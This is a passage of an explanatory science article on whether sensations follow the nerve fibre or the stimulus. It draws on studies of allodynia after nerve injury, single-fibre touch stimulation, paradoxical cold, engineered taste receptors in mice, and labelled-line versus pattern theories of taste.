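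The source of this feeling is uncertain because the Ghent surgeons also leave the clitoris under the base of the penis, with its other nerve intact, so that the patient can still stimulate it. Pressing or moving the penis also stimulates the clitoris, so a patient may feel ordinary touch in the forearm skin and erotic feeling from the clitoris, and experience them as one sensation. Without this uncertainty, the result would be the best evidence from surgery that felt quality stays with a moved nerve.

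A touch on the neck can be erotic from one person and not from another, even though the same fibres carry it, so "erotic" may describe what the touch means to someone as much as its sensory quality. People can also easily confuse an erotic sensation with a pleasant one. These patients have usually waited years for the operation, so they have good reason to hope for a particular result.

A fairer test, suggested by the thumb flaps, could compare patients whose forearm skin is connected only to the groin nerve, which normally serves ordinary skin, with patients whose forearm skin is also connected to the clitoral nerve. An experimenter would touch the tip of the penis out of the patient's sight, too lightly to move its base, and ask what the patient felt and where. If only the second group described something unlike a touch on ordinary skin, the clitoral nerve and its connections would be the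 likely reason. If both groups gave the same descriptions, the erotic feeling would more probably come from the buried clitoris or from what the touch means to the patient.

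## Why can gentle touch hurt after a nerve injury?

Gentle touch can hurt after a nerve injury because pain fibres have grown into the skin's touch organs, or because the spinal cord now passes signals from ordinary touch fibres to pain pathways. Evidence for the change in the skin comes mainly from mice. The change in the spinal cord is easier to study in people because an injection of capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, produces a brief version of it.

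Allodynia is pain from a normally painless stimulus, such as a sleeve brushing against the arm. It is a typical symptom of neuropathic pain, which comes from damage to the sensory nerves or their pathways and affects about 7% of people, according to Polgár, Gutierrez-Mecinas and colleagues in *Chemogenetic inhibition of Grpr- and/or Npff-expressing spinal neurons in mice* (2026). Allodynia is therefore probably the most common way for a stimulus to acquire a new felt quality after an injury. However, more patients with neuropathic pain have pain that comes on by itself, as phantom pain often does, than have allodynia, according to Zeng, Powell and Woolf in *Mechanism-based nonopioid analgesic targets* (2025).

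In allodynia, gentle touch causes pain. Because the felt quality no longer matches the stimulus, allodynia is a better test of what determines felt quality than most nerve transfers are.

### Pain fibres in a touch organ

A nociceptor is a nerve fibre that normally responds to harmful stimuli and whose activity people normally feel as pain. In *Neuropathic pain caused by miswiring and abnormal end organ targeting*, Gangadharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tracked nociceptors and touch fibres in living mice for 42 weeks after an injury. They tied off and cut two branches of the nerve to the hind paw, which left the middle toe numb, but spared the sural nerve, a third branch that serves the paw's outer edge. Some mice had fluorescent touch fibres and others had fluorescent nociceptors, so the team could repeatedly photograph the fibres through the skin of the same toe. They also pressed the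 toe with fine filaments of different stiffness and recorded when the mouse pulled its paw away.

| Time since injury | What made the mouse withdraw its paw | Nociceptors in the toe | Touch fibres in the toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | Nothing, not even harmful pressure | None | None |
| About 8 weeks | Harmful pressure | Returning | None |
| 16 weeks | Harmful pressure, and gentle pressure about as often as before the injury | Still increasing | None |
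| 20 to 42 weeks | Gentle pressure, much more readily than before the injury | Dense network | None |

The new nociceptors were branches of the uninjured sural nerve, and they disappeared from the toe when the team also cut that nerve at the end of the experiment. They had grown along small blood vessels and reproduced the layout of the lost fibres almost exactly, but their endings were abnormal. They stopped just beneath the outermost layer of the skin, which nociceptors normally reach, and many ended in Meissner corpuscles.

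In a healthy corpuscle, a thick touch fibre winds through the middle and any thin fibres stay near the edge. Under an electron microscope, the corpuscles in the injured toes contained no touch fibres, and thin fibres wound through them instead, sometimes at the centre. Recordings from the sural nerve showed that thin fibres serving the toe now fired in response to gentle pressure, which they don't normally do. Inflammation can also make nociceptors more sensitive, but the team found no build-up of immune cells, and drugs against the usual inflammatory signals didn't relieve the allodynia.

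To test whether the nociceptors caused the allodynia, Gangadharan and colleagues killed most of them with a toxin. Gentle pressure on the once-numb toe then no longer provoked an exaggerated response, but the outer edge of the paw, which the sural nerve had served all along, stayed hypersensitive. When the team killed nociceptors by another method, 24 weeks after the injury, the allodynia in the toe also disappeared, while the outer edge improved only partly and temporarily. The two areas had therefore become hypersensitive for different reasons.

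If the end organ determined the felt quality, pressing on a Meissner corpuscle that contained a nociceptor should have felt like touch. The mice behaved as if it hurt, which fits the labelled-line view that the quality depends on the fibre and its connections. Gangadharan and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that structures in the skin, rather than the nerve fibres, determine sensory specificity. Both can be right, because "specificity" can mean either which stimulus makes the fibre fire, which the corpuscle may determine, or what the animal feels when it fires, which the fibre determines.

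But the experiment doesn't prove that the corpuscles cause the allodynia. The nociceptors didn't reach the outer skin, and this may have made them more sensitive by crowding their receptor molecules together. The missing touch fibres may also contribute, since touch signals normally help suppress pain signals in the spinal cord. Killing the nociceptors would stop the allodynia in any of these cases. The timing also varies between injuries. In rats with a damaged median nerve, *The course of mechanical allodynia differs between forelimb innervation territories* (2025) reports allodynia in the affected skin within two weeks, probably too early for the cut nerve to have regrown.

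Something similar may happen in another touch organ, the Merkel cell, which normally works with touch fibres. *NKG2D receptor ligands are cell surface biomarkers* (2025) mentions experiments on dry skin in which nociceptors connected to Merkel cells, and the suspected result is chronic itch. If that is correct, what an animal feels when a touch organ is pressed depends on the kind of fibre connected to it, and may not be touch.

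### How touch signals reach the pain pathway

The hypersensitive outer edge of the paw needs another explanation, because its nerve was never cut and killing nociceptors barely reduced the hypersensitivity. Touch fibres have side branches in the dorsal horn, the part of the spinal cord where sensory signals arrive. Some cells there, called projection cells, send pain signals to the brain. In 1965, Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall proposed that a balance of excitation and inhibition in the dorsal horn acts as a gate that controls how much sensory input reaches these cells.

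*Characterisation of neurotensin-expressing interneurons in the mouse spinal dorsal horn* (2026) summarises a more detailed version from Lu and colleagues. A touch fibre excites the first of three relay cells in a chain that leads to a projection cell. The fibre also excites an inhibitory cell, which releases the chemical glycine onto the first relay cell. In a healthy animal, this stops the relay cell from firing, so the signal goes no further. If the inhibition weakens after an injury, the relay cells fire one after another and a gentle touch excites the projection cell, which normally signals pain.

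Touch signals can get further than usual during inflammation. In *Enhanced expression of spinal PTP1B contributes to peripheral inflammation-induced glycinergic disinhibition* (2026), electrical stimulation just strong enough to activate touch fibres made 11 of 20 cells of one excitatory type fire in mice with an inflamed paw, compared with 1 of 20 in healthy mice. The touch fibres themselves may hardly change. *A distributed coding logic for thermosensation and inflammatory pain* (2025) reports almost the same responses to gentle brushing before and during a kind of inflammation that makes brushing painful.

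It's less certain that Lu and colleagues identified the right chain. Polgár and colleagues partly silenced two groups of cells in its last relay in mice. The mice spent much less time biting at skin injected with an itch-producing chemical, but the silencing didn't reduce their sensitivity to touch after a nerve injury. Part of the supposed allodynia circuit may therefore be an itch circuit. However, another team reported in a preprint that silencing one of the same groups greatly reduced the hypersensitivity. That team injected almost four times as much of the virus that makes the cells susceptible to silencing, so reducing allodynia may require stronger silencing than reducing itch.

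The cortex may also affect the balance. In *Spinal Dorsal Horn Neurons Receiving Descending Input from the Primary Somatosensory Cortex*, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2025) found that some spinal cord cells in male rats receive excitation from touch fibres, inhibition from local cells and direct input from S1. Signals from S1 contributed to the rats' allodynia. S1 can therefore influence whether a touch is painful through its connections to the spinal cord, even if its own map of the body doesn't change.

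### Stimulating touch fibres before and after capsaicin

Torebjörk, Lundberg and LaMotte (1992), in *Central changes in processing of mechanoreceptive input in capsaicin-induced secondary hyperalgesia*, tested whether activity in touch fibres can come to feel painful. They inserted a fine electrode into a leg nerve in each of six volunteers and adjusted it until weak pulses felt like a light touch on a small patch of the foot or lower leg, which is how electrical stimulation of touch fibres normally feels. The pulses stimulated the nerve directly, bypassing the receptors in the skin.

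The experimenters then injected capsaicin one or two centimetres from the patch. It burned intensely, but the pain usually disappeared within 15 minutes. For an hour or two afterwards, stroking a wide area of undamaged skin around the injection felt sore or burning. Once this area included the patch, the experimenters repeated the same pulses.

In 11 of 14 experiments, the pulses now produced pain as well as touch. The volunteers usually described the pain as a burning soreness, and most often felt it in the same place as the touch. In one experiment, the pulses produced touch and soreness 14 minutes after the injection. By 39 minutes, the sore area had shrunk and no longer included the patch, and the same pulses again produced only touch.

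In another 11 experiments, the team measured how strong the pulses had to be to be felt as touch or as pain. The pain threshold fell in seven of them, sometimes almost to the touch threshold. The touch threshold hardly changed, so the electrode probably hadn't moved. In three experiments they also numbed the patch of skin, and the pain threshold stayed low, which suggests a change in the spinal cord or brain rather than in the skin.

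The volunteers didn't know exactly when the pulses were coming, and the experimenters asked them to rate the strength of the pain rather than its unpleasantness. As far as the volunteers could follow that instruction, the pulses produced a new felt quality and not merely a touch they now disliked.

Seven of the 25 experiments showed no change, and one volunteer had five positive results and five negative ones. Torebjörk and colleagues suspect that the stimulation was sometimes too weak or too brief. Stimulation often caused pain at fifty pulses a second but typically not at five. The pain usually began at least half a second after the touch, so it seems to have built up as the signals accumulated.

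A more serious objection is that the electrode may also have excited a few nociceptors, whose signals were too weak to feel until capsaicin made the spinal cord more responsive. Torebjörk and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the pain sometimes came on as quickly as the touch did, which suggested fast fibres. But quick onset doesn't rule out nociceptors. Bouchatta, Thorell and colleagues (2026), in *Coding of mechanical pain by myelinated and unmyelinated nociceptors*, report that some human nociceptors have myelin, the insulation that makes fibres fast, and signal sharp pain rapidly.

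People with a rare mutation provide better evidence that touch fibres are involved. They lack working PIEZO2, a channel that touch receptors need to respond to light contact, but they can still feel pressure and most of the pain it causes. *Nobel somatosensations and pain* describes an experiment in which capsaicin did not give them touch-evoked pain. Their nociceptors evidently couldn't produce it without the normal signals from touch fibres.

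Touch fibres don't account for all the tenderness around an injury. Leone, Lenoir and van den Broeke (2024), in *Assessing signs of central sensitization*, conclude that touch fibres contribute little or nothing to the heightened response to pinpricks. In one of their own experiments, strong electrical stimulation of the skin left 21 volunteers with a tender area around the stimulated spot. The volunteers called 30–70% of pinpricks there painful, but at most 6% of touches with a rounded tip. A result for pinpricks may therefore not hold for a brush.

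### Does a touch fibre still have a label?

The mouse's toe and the volunteer's leg both involve a gentle stimulus that hurts, but the signals take different routes.

| Condition | Fibre that a gentle stroke excites | Where its signals go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy skin | Touch fibre | Touch pathway | Touch |
| Nociceptors in the touch organs | Nociceptor | Pain pathway | Withdrawal and avoidance in mice |
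| Weakened spinal inhibition | Touch fibre | Touch pathway and pain pathway | Touch with burning soreness in people |

In the toe, the felt quality appears to depend on which fibre is active. But in the leg, the same fibres produced touch at first, touch with pain 15 minutes later, and touch alone again by the end. Touch fibres are therefore not labelled lines, if a labelled line is a nerve fibre whose activity always produces one quality.

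A defender of labelled lines can reply that the label belongs to the central pathway, not to the fibre in the skin. On this view, activity in the pain pathway feels like pain whatever starts it, and capsaicin merely lets touch signals enter that pathway. This explains why the volunteers felt touch and pain together, since the signals were also still travelling up the touch pathway. In Hurley and Noë's terms, this is dominance of felt quality, though in a pathway that starts in the spinal cord rather than in an area of cortex.

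The reply is testable, though, only if someone says in advance which cells carry the label. Otherwise, the label could be moved further into the brain whenever a fibre produces an unexpected feeling. The spinal cord has no clear candidates. *Central sensitization and pain hypersensitivity* (2018) describes recordings from monkeys in which capsaicin strengthened the response to pinpricks in two types of spinal cell, one that responds mainly to harmful stimuli and another that also responds to gentle ones. Activity in the second type can't always signal pain. The label might instead lie in how strongly such cells fire, in which cells fire together, or somewhere higher in the nervous system.

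Even so, neither kind of allodynia requires any pathway to acquire a new felt quality. Touch hurts because it now reaches a pathway that already produced pain. This reassigns the stimulus, but it doesn't make the touch pathway itself feel like something else.

### What can a mouse's behaviour tell us about pain?

Most experiments on allodynia use mice or rats, and the usual measure is the lightest press on a paw that makes the animal pull it away. As with Sperry's rats, this withdrawal could be only a spinal reflex. In people, the reflex and the feeling of pain tend to occur together. Leone and colleagues found that tender skin came with a lower threshold for the withdrawal reflex in every experiment that measured the threshold. In one of these, the strength of shock needed to trigger the reflex correlated at 0.74 with the strength needed to cause pain. But in some experiments the reflex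 became stronger while the volunteers' pain ratings did not rise.

Gangadharan's mice show another limitation of this measure. At 16 weeks, the toe contained no detectable touch fibres, yet the mice withdrew from gentle pressure about as often as they had before the injury. They probably weren't feeling normal touch, but the withdrawal test alone would have suggested a full recovery.

The team therefore gave the mice a choice between a dark chamber, which mice normally prefer, and a bright one. Whenever a mouse was in the dark chamber, an experimenter lightly touched its toe with a filament. At 24 weeks the injured mice left for the bright chamber, while mice given a sham operation did not. Leaving a preferred place takes more than a spinal reflex, so this is good evidence that the injured mice found the touch unpleasant.

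Avoidance is weaker evidence for pain in particular, since a mouse might also avoid an intense itch. When Polgár and colleagues activated one group of spinal cells in earlier work, mice bit their skin as if it itched and also licked and guarded their paws as if they hurt. Pain is the most likely explanation in Gangadharan's mice because nociceptors are involved. But that inference relies on what people feel when their nociceptors fire, so it assumes part of what the experiment might otherwise have shown about felt quality.

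### Which kind do patients have?

Firm pressure on a nerve can help distinguish the two kinds in people, because it blocks myelinated fibres, including those for touch, before the thin unmyelinated ones. Torebjörk and colleagues compressed a nerve at the wrist in three volunteers until the back of the hand was numb to touch. Capsaicin injected there burned as much as it did in the other hand, but stroking the skin around the injection didn't hurt until they released the nerve and touch returned. They cite similar tests suggesting that fast, myelinated fibres carry at least some of the touch-evoked pain in certain patients with nerve injuries. If stroking still hurt during the block, the thin fibres would have to be responsible, as in the mouse's toe.

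*Dynamic and static components of mechanical hyperalgesia in human hairy skin* (Koltzenburg, Lundberg and Torebjörk, 1992) reports two patterns of pain after minor skin injuries. Large myelinated fibres carried the pain from brushing, which spread into the undamaged skin around the injury. Unmyelinated fibres carried the pain from steady pressure, which occurred only in the injured area. A patient could easily have both patterns.

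There is no direct evidence that nociceptors take over touch organs in humans. *The relationship of nerve fibre pathology to sensory function in entrapment neuropathy* (2014) reports that skin samples from people with carpal tunnel syndrome, in which a nerve is squeezed at the wrist, had a normal number of Meissner corpuscles, most of which still had a myelinated fibre. This doesn't rule out a takeover after worse injuries, such as a cut nerve. Sedaghat (2026), in *Can the Quality of Peripheral Nerve Regeneration Influence the Development of Chronic Postsurgical Pain?*, concludes that it is not yet known whether faulty regrowth independently contributes to lasting pain after surgery, since much of the evidence comes from animals. Weber and colleagues scanned patients with repaired hand nerves who also had misrouted fibres, but none found vibration painful, perhaps because enough of their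 touch fibres had returned to prevent it.

A self-experiment suggests that the order in which fibres return could matter. In 1908, W. H. R. Rivers and Henry Head described four years of tests on Head's arm after a deliberate nerve injury. Feeling returned in two stages, first with "exquisite pain and hyperaesthesia" and only later with normal sensation. Gangadharan and colleagues think their results help to explain this, since their mice had nociceptors without touch fibres and never reached the second stage. But nobody could look at the fibres in Head's skin, and he was testing his own theory on himself.

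Faulty regrowth might also cause lasting pain even if no nociceptors enter touch organs. Capsaicin opens the spinal route for only an hour or two, so something else must keep it open in patients who have allodynia for years. Xie, Strong and Zhang (2017), in *Active Nerve Regeneration with Failed Target Reinnervation Drives Persistent Neuropathic Pain*, gave rats the same injury as Gangadharan's mice and treated the cut nerve ends with a protein that inhibits nerve growth. This prevented or reversed the signs of pain, and the benefit far outlasted the treatment. They propose that the pain persists because fibres keep growing but never reach the skin.

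In fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain and fatigue, the touch fibres may behave abnormally. Israel, Berwick and colleagues (2025), in *Aβ low threshold mechanoreceptors contribute to sensory abnormalities in fibromyalgia*, report that 24% of one group of patients had recently had intense pain from light touch. Antibodies from patients made mice's touch fibres more sensitive to pressure and cold. In recordings from patients, however, touch fibres responded less than normal to pressure, so overactive touch fibres can't easily explain the painful touch. An unusually large share of the fibres did respond to cold, which might explain why patients often describe cooling of the skin as tingling or pins and needles. Those are roughly the sensations one would expect if cold were setting off touch fibres.

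## If a receptor is exchanged but its nerve fibre is kept, which sensation follows?

The sensation usually follows the nerve fibre rather than the stimulus. When heat excites a fibre that normally responds to cold, people feel cold. Mice eagerly drink a bitter substance if biologists have put a receptor for it in the cells that normally sense sugar. The mouse experiments are weaker evidence about felt quality, since mice can't report what they taste.

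The nerve injuries that cause allodynia change many things at once. Experimenters can instead leave the nerve and its connections intact and change only what makes the fibre fire, most directly by using an electrode to bypass the receptor.

### One fibre at a time

Around 1980, Erik Torebjörk and José Ochoa, and separately Åke Vallbo, stimulated single touch fibres in awake people. They pushed a needle electrode into a nerve in the arm until it picked up the impulses of one fibre. They prodded the hand to find which patch of skin the fibre served and whether it fired briefly or steadily under pressure. They then sent weak pulses through the same electrode, and the volunteer described any feeling and where it seemed to be.

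The hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 touch fibres of four types, according to *Properties of cutaneous mechanoreceptors in the human hand related to touch sensation* (1984). Physiologists link each type to a different end organ.

| End organ | What normally excites the fibre | Sensation from stimulating one fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Meissner corpuscle | Changing contact on a small patch | Vibration, buzzing or tingling at a small spot |
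| Pacinian corpuscle | Vibration | Vibration over a larger area |
| Merkel cell | Steady pressure on a small patch | Pressure or pulling at a point |
| Ruffini ending | Steady pressure and stretching of the skin | Broad pressure or squeezing with blurred edges |

Ochoa and Torebjörk usually got no clear sensation from the fibres of Ruffini endings, and later attempts produced anything from buzzing to pain. Watkins, Durao de Carvalho Amante and colleagues (2022) corrected this account in *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans*. They stimulated 18 Ruffini fibres in 12 people, and every fibre produced pressure, light touch or squeezing. The felt area was typically 8 mm across, compared with less than 1 mm for Merkel fibres. Several volunteers said it felt as if someone else's finger were pressing on them. Different equipment may explain the earlier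 failures. Those failures were also hard to interpret, because when a volunteer feels nothing, the current may not have excited the fibre.

Stimulating a Ruffini fibre with faster pulses generally made the feeling of pressure stronger without changing its quality. For two fibres in a fingertip, faster pulses also produced a feeling of tension on the nail. The general pattern is what we would expect from a labelled line, in which the choice of fibre determines the quality of the sensation and the fibre's firing rate determines its intensity.

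However, Watkins and colleagues continued with a fibre only if the sensation was in the patch of skin the fibre served and was pulsing or steady, as expected for that type of fibre. In the one experiment where they counted every fibre, 46 of 104 produced a matching sensation. This selection partly explains the contrast between vibration and steady pressure. The contrast between Merkel and Ruffini fibres is more convincing, because the sensations from both had to be steady and people still described them differently.

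Some qualities of touch may need more than one fibre. Ruffini fibres help people sense the position of their fingers, but none of these volunteers felt a finger move. When a current excites many touch fibres at once, people typically feel pins and needles or an electric shock, which suggests that ordinary touch depends on the timing of activity across fibres. The sensation from a touch fibre can also change, since the same pulses could feel painful after a capsaicin injection.

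### Heat that feels cold

A hot stimulus can feel cold even without surgery or an electrode. The skin has small "cold spots" where a cool probe feels distinctly cold. In 1895, the physiologist Max von Frey reported that a probe above about 45 °C could also feel cold on these spots, an effect called paradoxical cold.

In 1952, Eberhard Dodt and Yngve Zotterman found a likely explanation by recording from cold fibres in cats' tongues. The fibres stopped firing as the tongue warmed but started again at around 45 °C. If human cold fibres do the same, heating a cold spot to that temperature sends the brain the signal it normally gets from cooling.

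The effect depends on heating a very small area. A hot object pressed against the whole palm also excites fibres for warmth and pain, and it feels hot. The cold fibres still fire, so either the other signals mask the coldness or the brain combines all the signals into one sensation. The experiments on itch and taste have the same ambiguity.

### A bitter receptor in a sweet-sensing cell

A taste bud contains 50 to 100 cells, and each taste-sensing cell mainly detects one of five qualities: sweet, bitter, sour, salty or umami (savoury). The cell passes its signal to a nerve fibre that runs to the brainstem. Biologists can give one kind of taste cell a receptor molecule normally found in another kind, without altering the nerve.

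In 2005, the laboratories of Charles Zuker and Nicholas Ryba engineered mice to make the human receptor for a group of plant compounds that people find bitter. Ordinary mice are largely indifferent to these compounds. Mice that made the receptor in their bitter-sensing cells avoided them, while mice that made it in their sweet-sensing cells strongly preferred them to water. Both groups had the same receptor and tasted the same compounds, so the difference in their behaviour must have come from the cell and its connections.

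The receptor doesn't need to be related to taste. The same laboratories gave mice a modified opioid receptor that responded to a synthetic drug mice normally can't taste. Mice with this receptor in their sweet-sensing cells were attracted to the drug, and mice with it in their bitter-sensing cells avoided it.

Another of their experiments tested whether the bitter pathway has to be used before it works. The mice lacked an enzyme that taste cells need to signal bitterness until the experimenters restored it in the bitter-sensing cells in adulthood. Within days, the mice avoided bitter substances normally, so the connections for avoidance had formed without bitter signals. A mouse therefore probably doesn't have to learn what activity in its bitter fibres means, though the experiment can't show how bitterness felt to a mouse tasting it for the first time.

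### Capsaicin that causes itching

Taste tests mostly measure whether an animal wants more or less of something. Itch tests can be more specific, because a mouse tends to wipe a sore cheek with its front paw and scratch an itchy one with its hind paw.

In 2013, Liang Han, Xinzhong Dong and colleagues used this difference to test a group of nerve cells they suspected of signalling itch. They bred mice that had the capsaicin receptor only in those cells. When they injected capsaicin into the cheek, the mice scratched it but didn't show the usual signs of pain. In other mice, the team killed the same cells, which greatly reduced scratching in response to several itch-producing chemicals but left sensitivity to pain intact.

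This is good evidence that the response depends on which nerve cells capsaicin excites. But an ordinary mouse's itch cells also have the capsaicin receptor, and capsaicin still mostly produces signs of pain, so activity in these cells doesn't always lead to scratching. A defender of labelled lines would say that pain signals suppress itch in the spinal cord, which is also why hard scratching brings relief. On this view, the cells still signal itch, but the mouse scratches only when its pain fibres are inactive.

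A 2020 experiment by Behrang Sharif, Philippe Séguéla and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They activated the same group of nerve cells in mice by different means. The mice scratched when a chemical acted through the cells' slower signalling system, but mostly behaved as if in pain when light opened fast ion channels in the cells. The capsaicin receptor is also an ion channel, so the type of receptor can't be the whole explanation. The rhythm of firing may matter, and if it does, knowing which fibre is active isn't always enough to predict the response.

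### How new taste cells find the right fibre

A taste cell lives for only 5 to 20 days, but the nerve cells that carry its signals persist. Each new sweet-sensing cell must therefore connect to a nerve cell whose signals already lead to the right response. Lee, Macpherson and colleagues (2017), in *Rewiring the taste system*, found part of the mechanism by comparing gene activity in sweet-sensing and bitter-sensing cells. The bitter-sensing cells made over 100 times as much of the protein Sema3A as other taste cells, and a related protein, Sema7A, was concentrated in the sweet-sensing cells.

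Sema3A and Sema7A are semaphorins, a family of proteins that guide growing nerve fibres. Biologists discovered semaphorins in the early 1990s as repellents that keep fibres out of the wrong areas. Carulli, de Winter and Verhaagen (2021) explain in *Semaphorins in Adult Nervous System Plasticity and Disease* that many are still active in adults. In the tongue, Sema3A appears to attract bitter nerve cells and Sema7A sweet ones.

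To test this, Lee and colleagues changed which taste cells made the proteins. They washed the tongues of anaesthetised mice with solutions of each taste and watched the taste nerve cells through a small window in the skull, using a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. In ordinary mice, most nerve cells responded to only one taste. The table shows how many of the nerve cells that responded to bitter also responded to another taste.

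| Mice | Bitter-responding nerve cells that also responded to another taste |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9% |
| No working Sema3A | About half |
| Sema3A added to sweet-sensing cells | About half |
| Sema3A added to sweet-sensing cells, and none working elsewhere | 70% |

Adding Sema3A to sweet-sensing cells mainly produced nerve cells that responded to both bitter and sweet. These became about seven times as common and made up over 20% of all responding taste nerve cells. Adding Sema7A to bitter-sensing cells had a similar effect. When the team added Sema7A to sour-sensing cells, most of the nerve cells that responded to sour also responded to sweet.

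The rewiring was therefore extensive but incomplete. Popular Science's *We finally know how your tongue tells your brain what you’re tasting* describes the cells' functions as "swapped", which is too strong, because many nerve cells gained a second input and others stayed normal. The imaging could also have missed some rewiring, because a nerve cell that switched completely from bitter to sweet input would have looked like an ordinary sweet nerve cell.

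The evidence from behaviour is much weaker. Lee and colleagues offered water and bitter solutions to the mice with the most disrupted wiring. Unlike ordinary mice, these mice did not distinguish moderately bitter solutions from water. However, each group had only four mice for quinine, a bitter drug, and three for each of two other bitter substances, and the experimenters knew which group each mouse was in.

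The mice lost some of their aversion to bitterness, but the paper doesn't report that they came to like it. The tests didn't include sugar, which would have been more revealing because the mice should have found it less attractive, or even repellent, if their bitter nerve cells now responded to it. The Kavli Foundation's *How the Tongue Keeps Its Tastes Straight* attributes the drinking test to mice with the sweet semaphorin in their bitter-sensing cells, but the paper's behavioural results come from the mice with Sema3A in their sweet-sensing cells. The mice with the sweet semaphorin might have been expected to find bitter substances attractive.

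It is unclear why the mice avoided bitter substances less. The taste nerve as a whole responded to bitter as strongly as before, so a weaker signal doesn't explain the change. One possibility is that some sweet nerve cells had connected to bitter-sensing cells, so quinine caused attraction and aversion at once. Another is that the brain compares activity across many nerve cells, and the rewiring had made the pattern for bitter more like the pattern for sweet. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knew whether a nerve cell that responded to both tastes was originally a sweet or a bitter one.

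### Crossed taste nerves

Surgeons can also change a taste nerve's input by rerouting it to another part of the tongue. In rats, the chorda tympani nerve serves taste buds at the front of the tongue and responds strongly to salt. The glossopharyngeal nerve serves the back and responds more strongly to quinine. In 1967, Bruce Oakley reported joining each nerve to the far end of the other, so that it grew into the other's part of the tongue. Each nerve then responded more like the one that normally served its new region.

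The tissue had at least partly reset what the nerve responded to, but individual fibres may not have switched from salt to bitter. Both nerves contain fibres of several kinds, so a bitter fibre from the front of the tongue might have grown to the back and connected to the many bitter-sensing cells there, perhaps guided by Sema3A. The nerve as a whole would then respond more to quinine even if every fibre had kept its old quality.

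Camille King, Alan Spector and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour in 2008. Rats normally gape when they taste quinine, and this reflex depends on the nerve to the back of the tongue. The team cut both this nerve and the chorda tympani, and found that gaping fully recovered if either one grew into the back of the tongue. The chorda tympani could therefore produce a response that normally requires the other nerve. The simplest explanation is that its bitter fibres were already connected to the gaping reflex, and the surgery gave them enough input to trigger it without changing the meaning of their signal.

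The surgical transfer of finger skin to a thumb mainly tested where sensations are felt. Crossing the taste nerves tested their quality, but the matching of fibres to taste cells may have prevented the mismatch that the test required.

### A single line or a pattern?

In the late 1930s, Carl Pfaffmann began recording from single taste fibres in cats, hoping to find one type of fibre for each basic taste. *Neuroscience of taste* (Hellekant, 2024) reports that he instead found fibres that responded to both salt and acid, or to both quinine and acid. He concluded that the brain identifies tastes from the pattern of activity across all the fibres. Robert Erickson later supported this view with recordings from rats.

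A simple example shows why a pattern might be necessary. Suppose one fibre responds best to sugar and another to quinine.

| Taste | Impulses per second in the sugar fibre | Impulses per second in the quinine fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sugar | 20 | 0 |
| Strong sugar | 60 | 15 |
| Weak quinine | 2 | 15 |

The quinine fibre fires equally fast for strong sugar and weak quinine, so the brain can't use this fibre alone to tell them apart, but it can by comparing the two fibres. Kinnamon and Finger (2019), in *Recent advances in taste transduction and signaling*, compare this to colour vision, where a dim blue light excites mainly one type of cone but a brighter one also excites the others.

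Researchers still disagree about how often this problem arises in real taste fibres. In 2015, two teams imaged taste nerve cells in mice. Barretto and colleagues used fairly weak solutions and found that most cells responded to one taste. Wu and colleagues found that most responded to more than one at moderate to high concentrations. Kinnamon and Finger think the two teams' data differ less than their conclusions. But Lee and colleagues later found that nerve cells in ordinary mice stayed selective for sweet or bitter even with extremely strong solutions, which is difficult to reconcile with Wu's results.

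Hellekant objects that Pfaffmann chose the wrong animal. Cats can't taste sugar, and the substances that matter most to them are amino acids in meat, so there was little reason to expect their taste fibres to match human categories. In marmoset monkeys, the fibres fell into three main groups that responded best to sweet, sour or bitter substances. But some sweeteners also excited the bitter group, which may explain why the animals liked them less than sugars.

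The case for labelled lines would be stronger if changing activity in one group of fibres changed one taste. Miraculin, a protein from a West African berry, allows this test because it makes acids activate the sweet receptor. After tasting it, people find that a lemon tastes like a sweet orange, and marmosets drank more than twice as much of the sour solutions as before. Acids now strongly excited the marmosets' sweet fibres, while the response of their sour fibres did not change significantly. *The sweet taste quality is linked to a cluster of taste fibers* reports that lactisole, a substance that blocks sweetness, reduced both the response of macaques' sweet fibres and the animals' preference for sweet things.

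Hellekant considers the miraculin result clear support for labelled lines. The result shows that activity in the sweet fibres affects what the animals choose. But increasing activity in one group of fibres also changes the pattern across all the fibres, so a pattern theorist would have predicted the same result.

The engineered mice have the same limitation. A bitter substance that acts on sweet-sensing cells should produce much the same nerve activity as sugar, so the mouse should be attracted to it whether its brain reads one line or a pattern. *The receptors and cells for mammalian taste* (2006) describes taste cells as "dedicated sensors wired to elicit stereotypic responses", and the receptor exchanges support that description. But *The sweet taste quality is linked to a cluster of taste fibers* points out that the exchanges do not show how the nerve carries the information from those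 cells.

Stimulating single fibres in people is a better test, at least for touch. It can produce a pressure that feels like someone's finger, whereas we would expect something vague or unfamiliar if a fibre's activity meant nothing without activity in other fibres. A pattern theorist could reply that one active fibre among thousands of inactive ones is also a pattern. That reply matters only if activity in the other fibres changes the quality the first one produces. Something like this may happen with capsaicin, which makes a mouse scratch when it excites only the itch cells but mostly causes signs of pain when it also excites pain cells.

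By 1974, recordings from squirrel monkeys had persuaded Pfaffmann to accept a compromise in which groups of fibres signal the main tastes and the pattern across fibres may signal finer differences. This fits the touch experiments, where stimulating a single fibre can produce a sensation of pressure or vibration, but nobody has reported the feel of silk from one fibre.

### What did the mice taste?

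The engineered mice treated the bitter substance as worth drinking. It may have tasted sweet to them, but mice are also attracted to umami, and the substance might instead have been pleasant in some way that has no human equivalent.

Avoidance is just as ambiguous, because a mouse that refuses vinegar may be avoiding a sting rather than a sour taste. *Differential Effect of TRPV1 Modulators on Neural and Behavioral Responses* (Rhyu, Ozdener and Lyall, 2024) reports that mice without the channel that sour-sensing cells use to detect acid still avoid acids. They lose most of this aversion only if they also lack certain nerve cells that respond to irritation in the mouth.

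Activating the same taste cells can also lead to opposite behaviour. Kinnamon and Finger discuss two experiments in which light activated the sour-sensing cells of mice. The mice avoided the stimulation in one experiment, but thirsty mice responded by drinking in the other. The response alone doesn't identify the taste quality, because some of these cells may signal the taste of water, or thirst may change how the animal responds to a sour signal.

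An experimenter could find out more by making the engineered mice ill after they drank sugar water. Animals avoid a taste they associate with illness, as well as tastes that resemble it. If the mice then refused the bitter substance but still drank an umami solution, they would have grouped the substance with sugar specifically, rather than with things they liked in general. The sugar and the bitter substance could still both taste like something no human has experienced.

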